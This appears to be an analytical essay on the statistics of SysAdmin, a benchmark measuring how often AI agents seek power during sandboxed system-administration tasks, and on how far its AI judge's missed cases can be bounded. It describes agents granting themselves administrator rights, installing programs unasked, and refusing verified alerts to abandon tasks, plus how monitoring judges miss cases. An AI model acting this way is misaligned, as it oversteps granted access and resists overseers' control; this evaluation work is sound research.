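*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested how often AI agents seek power while doing routine computer administration. An AI judge read all the transcripts, and the team used human labels to correct its verdicts. The evaluation is unusually easy to check because the team reports the counts behind the correction and states where it relied on an assumption instead of reading transcripts.

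### The test

Power-seeking here means acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. Each agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off Linux computer, and receives ten tasks in a row in one conversation, with up to 25 turns for each. The agent can complete every task honestly, but seeking power would bring some advantage. For example, an agent that has to create a read-only account for an auditor could also give itself unlimited administrator rights.

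The four test conditions combine two changes to the system prompt. One adds a threat to terminate the agent if it passes fewer than 70% of the tests, and the other adds a notice that reviewers will look for shortcuts. Seven models each completed ten sessions of ten tasks in every condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the seven tested models. It received the system prompt, the commands and the agent's stated reasoning, and it flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%. The published rates correspond to 14 flags with neither change, 7 with the threat alone, 15 with the announcement alone and 15 with both, out of 700 tasks each. Even if all tasks were independent, the gap between 14 and 7 would be only about 1.5 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that the threat reduced power-seeking.

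The estimand is narrower than the paper's definition of power-seeking suggests. In some sessions the agent received a security alert, with the correct verification code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempted manipulation, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues report such refusals separately, as "resistance to goal modification", although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. This is defensible, since the alerts arrived as user messages, which an agent has some reason to distrust. But counting the refusals as power-seeking would give a far higher rate for the same transcripts.

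### The published correction

Two graduate researchers in AI safety read all 51 flagged tasks and confirmed power-seeking in 40. They also read 51 randomly chosen unflagged tasks and found no power-seeking. They then read an unstated number of additional unflagged tasks and again found none, so the team concluded that it could treat all 2,749 unflagged tasks as benign.

On that assumption the judge's sensitivity is 40/40, or 100%, and its specificity is 2,749/2,760, or 99.6%. The team put these values into the Rogan–Gladen formula, with the same specificity for every model. The flag counts below come from the published rates. The last column shows which rates are possible if the 11 overturned flags could belong to any of the models and the judge missed nothing:

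| Model | Flags in 400 tasks | Flag rate | Published corrected rate | Possible confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 1.50% | 1.03% | 0% to 1.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 1.25% | 0.78% | 0% to 1.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 6.00% | 5.56% | 3.25% to 6.00% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 | 0.75% | 0.28% | 0% to 0.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 2.00% | 1.54% | 0% to 2.00% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 1.25% | 0.78% | 0% to 1.25% |
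| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The published rates fit a specificity of about 99.53% better than the stated 99.6%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it changes no rate by more than 0.1 percentage points.

The pooled specificity matters more because it subtracts nearly the same number of false alarms from each model's count, just under two per 400 tasks. Grok 4 Fast had no flags, so the formula gives it a rate of about −0.5%, which the paper reports as zero. The formula is also unnecessary, since people read every flag and the team could have counted the confirmed ones for each model. The paper gives only the total number of confirmed flags.

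The false alarms were probably unevenly distributed. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of later tasks in its queue and often started on them without instructions, guessing what they required from their names. In one session it finished summarising a log in its second turn, then invented a "data processing pipeline" and installed two programs for it. The judge flagged this as unauthorised modification of the environment. Azarm and colleagues consider some of these flagged actions to be hallucinations or failures of capability, but they don't say whether the readers overturned the flags.

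If all 11 overturned flags came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, its rate would be 3.25%, and GPT-5 mini's would be 0.75% instead of 0.28%. If the readers confirmed the hallucinated work as power-seeking, excluding it would lower Gemini's rate further. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest confirmed rate in any case, since 3.25% is above the maximum for every other model, but the order of the others is uncertain.

*Instrumental Choices*, a similar benchmark of agents that can take forbidden shortcuts, also found large differences between models. Its adjusted rates include 17.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.8% for Qwen 3.5, and a few model-task combinations account for much of the shortcut-taking. When behaviour is this concentrated, a judge's errors may be too, so a pooled error rate is hard to justify.

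### What 51 unflagged tasks can rule out

For all 2,800 tasks together, the readings give a simple estimate. The flagged tasks contain 40 cases of power-seeking, and the random sample of unflagged tasks contains none:

(51/2,800) × (40/51) + (2,749/2,800) × (0/51) = 40/2,800 = 1.43%

This calculation treats each of the 51 sampled tasks as representing about 54 tasks, instead of assuming that the other unflagged tasks are benign. The team's assumption that they are benign gives the same estimate but removes the uncertainty about missed cases.

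The usual standard error has the same fault. A linear regression of the reference labels on the flag predicts 0 for an unflagged task and 0.78 for a flagged one. The residuals among the unflagged tasks are all zero, and people read every flagged task, so neither group adds sampling error. The standard error for these 2,800 tasks is therefore zero, and the 95% interval runs from 1.43% to 1.43%.

An exact bound avoids this problem. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. If a share π of the unflagged tasks is power-seeking, the probability that n randomly chosen ones contain no case is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of π at which this probability falls to 5%:

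(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 51, the limit is 5.7%. The approximation 3/n gives 5.9%. Drug-safety specialists often use this "rule of three", which is described in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

A miss rate of 5.7% among 2,749 unflagged tasks would mean about 157 missed cases. Adding the 40 confirmed ones gives 197 in 2,800, or 7.0%, almost five times the point estimate. The next table shows how the limits would fall if people read more unflagged tasks and still found nothing:

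| Unflagged tasks read, none power-seeking | Upper limit on the share missed | Missed tasks at that limit | Upper limit on the overall rate | Lowest compatible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 5.7% | 157 | 7.0% | 20% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 81 | 4.3% | 33% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 27 | 2.4% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 8 | 1.7% | 83% |
| All 2,749 | 0% | 0 | 1.4% | 100% |

The extra tasks that the annotators read would lower the bound, but an outsider can't tell by how much because the team didn't state the number of extra tasks. If the annotators read 49 more at random, the upper limit on the overall rate is 4.3%, and if they read 249 more, it is 2.4%.

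The formula is slightly too cautious because the annotators drew from a finite pool and read each task only once. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, use the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for this. Using that distribution here lowers the limits from 157, 27 and 8 missed tasks to 155, 25 and 6.

They also prove that to rule out m missed cases among N₀ unflagged items, any valid audit has to read on the order of N₀/m of them, even if it chooses them adaptively. For SysAdmin, showing that the judge caught at least half of all cases would take about 205 clean readings, roughly 150 more than the 51 in the stated sample.

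The true rate is probably well below 7%, since a rate that high would mean the annotators had been quite lucky in their sample. But judges can miss a great deal. *Catching One in Five* cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and Claude caught a far smaller share of the real errors in AI-written answers than people did. It also argues that a measured miss rate should be used to correct the reported figure, not just be listed beside it. In SysAdmin the measured miss rate is zero, so the correction leaves the reported figure unchanged, and only the upper limit shows how little evidence supports that zero.

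The 40 confirmed cases can't be used to estimate how many the judge missed. People found every one of them through a flag, so the judge's sensitivity among them would be 100% regardless. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend adds an imaginary error to each group, which SysAdmin's version of the formula leaves out. But with the published counts, their interval still runs only from 0.9% to 2.1%, because it counts the 2,749 assumed labels as real ones.

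### Other evidence about missed cases

Azarm and colleagues also ran a positive control, a test in which the behaviour should occur. In 40 additional sessions, they instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges, expand its activities and persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 sessions, and human evaluators agreed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that nobody can judge how much a clean result shows without such a control, and that laboratories almost never report one.

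The control shows that the judge can flag obvious power-seeking, but it provides little evidence about subtle cases. The judge normally sees the system prompt, which in these sessions instructed the agent to seek power. A session counted as a success if the judge flagged it once, so the judge could have missed other incidents in the same session. Even for behaviour this obvious, 40 successes out of 40 are consistent with a miss rate of up to 7.2%.

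Kaur's control is somewhat different. It measures how often the test brings out the harm in a reference model known to be capable of it. SysAdmin's control tests the judge, but it doesn't show whether these tasks would elicit power-seeking from a model that tends toward it but hasn't been instructed to act on that tendency.

The team's changes to the judge are another reason to read more unflagged tasks. Early versions flagged too much, so the team revised the prompts and tuned the judges to pass unnecessary use of administrator rights where that was standard practice. This is sensible, but removing false alarms can also make the judge miss real cases, which would all be among the unflagged tasks. The team doesn't report whether the prompts were final before the annotators began. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require evaluators to fix the selection rule and the audit rule before they see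 the audit labels.

Environment modification, one of five kinds of power-seeking, averaged 2.38% across the models, more than the overall rate of 1.82%. The overall flag is meant to cover all five kinds, so no single kind should be flagged more often than the overall rate. The figures for each kind must therefore be averages of graded scores or come from separate judges. GPT-5 mini's average score for resource acquisition was 0.037. Since the highest score in the transcripts is 1, at least 15 of its 400 tasks must have received some points, but only 3 received the overall flag. The other 12 or more are good candidates for human review.

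Evaluators could also sample the long unflagged tasks more heavily, since agents that needed 16 to 20 turns showed power-seeking 8.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for those that finished within five. They would still have to sample the short tasks and weight the results.

Small human checks are common, and some papers state the limits of theirs more clearly. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an annotator checked ten transcripts for each of three judges without seeing the verdict or the name of the tested model. Each judge had clearly passed only three of its ten. Finding no missed failures in three transcripts is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%. According to the paper, the check can detect serious miscalibration but can't give a tight error bound. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which studies judges that check answers against source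 documents, reports rule-of-three limits beside its human results, about 12% for false alarms and 10% for missed errors.

### Forty sessions or 400 tasks

The paper's standard error formula sets n to 40, the number of sessions for each model, although the flag rate is a share of 400 tasks. The choice of n makes a large difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a flag rate of 5.56%. Its 95% interval would run from zero to 13% with n = 40 and from 3.2% to 7.9% with n = 400, but the paper reports neither interval.

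The effective sample size is probably between 40, the number of sessions, and 400, the number of tasks. It would be 40 if all ten tasks in a session always had the same outcome, and 400 if the outcomes were independent. The tasks in a session share one conversation and one computer, so an agent that starts working ahead in its queue may do so several times. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within sessions, 400 tasks would carry about as much information as 210 independent ones. An outsider would need the number of confirmed cases in each session to calculate the right standard error.

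The same problem affects a model with no flags. If Grok 4 Fast's 400 tasks were independent, its flag rate would be at most 0.75%. If we instead count sessions, which are closer to independent, up to 7.2% of them could contain a flagged task. Grok 4 Fast also gave up early on difficult tasks, so it had fewer opportunities to misbehave.

None of this affects the limit of 7.0% for the 2,800 recorded tasks. That limit depends only on the random choice of unflagged tasks and the correctness of the annotators' labels, so it holds even if tasks within a session are strongly related. More sessions alone would not support a claim about system administration in general, because every session used the same ten tasks in the same order, as the team acknowledges.

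### The counts an outsider would need

A short table for each model would have been enough to calculate valid intervals without access to the transcripts:

| Count for each model | What the paper reports |
|---|---|
| Tasks judged, and number of sessions | 400 tasks in 40 sessions |
| Tasks flagged | Yes, as rounded rates |
| Flagged tasks read | All of them |
| Flagged tasks confirmed | Only the total for all models, 40 |
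| Unflagged tasks read, and how people chose them | 51 at random for all models together, plus an unstated number |
| Power-seeking cases among those unflagged tasks | None |
| Confirmed cases in each session | No |
| Tasks on which the two annotators disagreed | No |

The first six rows give an exact interval for the recorded tasks. The session counts would allow a clustered standard error, and the disagreements would show how far to trust the reference labels. Kaur proposes a longer template that also includes the number of responses per prompt, the correlation within clusters, the result of a positive control and the smallest difference the test was designed to detect.

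SysAdmin reports more than most safety evaluations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Azarm and colleagues give both. They also read every flag, took a random sample of the rest, and list their extrapolation as a limitation.

Publishing the missing counts would require no more reading, but precise results for individual models would require much more. If the 51 unflagged tasks that people read were spread evenly, each model had about seven, and finding no missed cases in seven is consistent with a miss rate of up to 35%. Each model has about 393 unflagged tasks. To rule out four or more missed cases among them, or about 1% of its tasks, people would have to read about 207 and find none. For all seven models, they would have to read roughly 1,450, just over half of the tasks that the judge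 passed.
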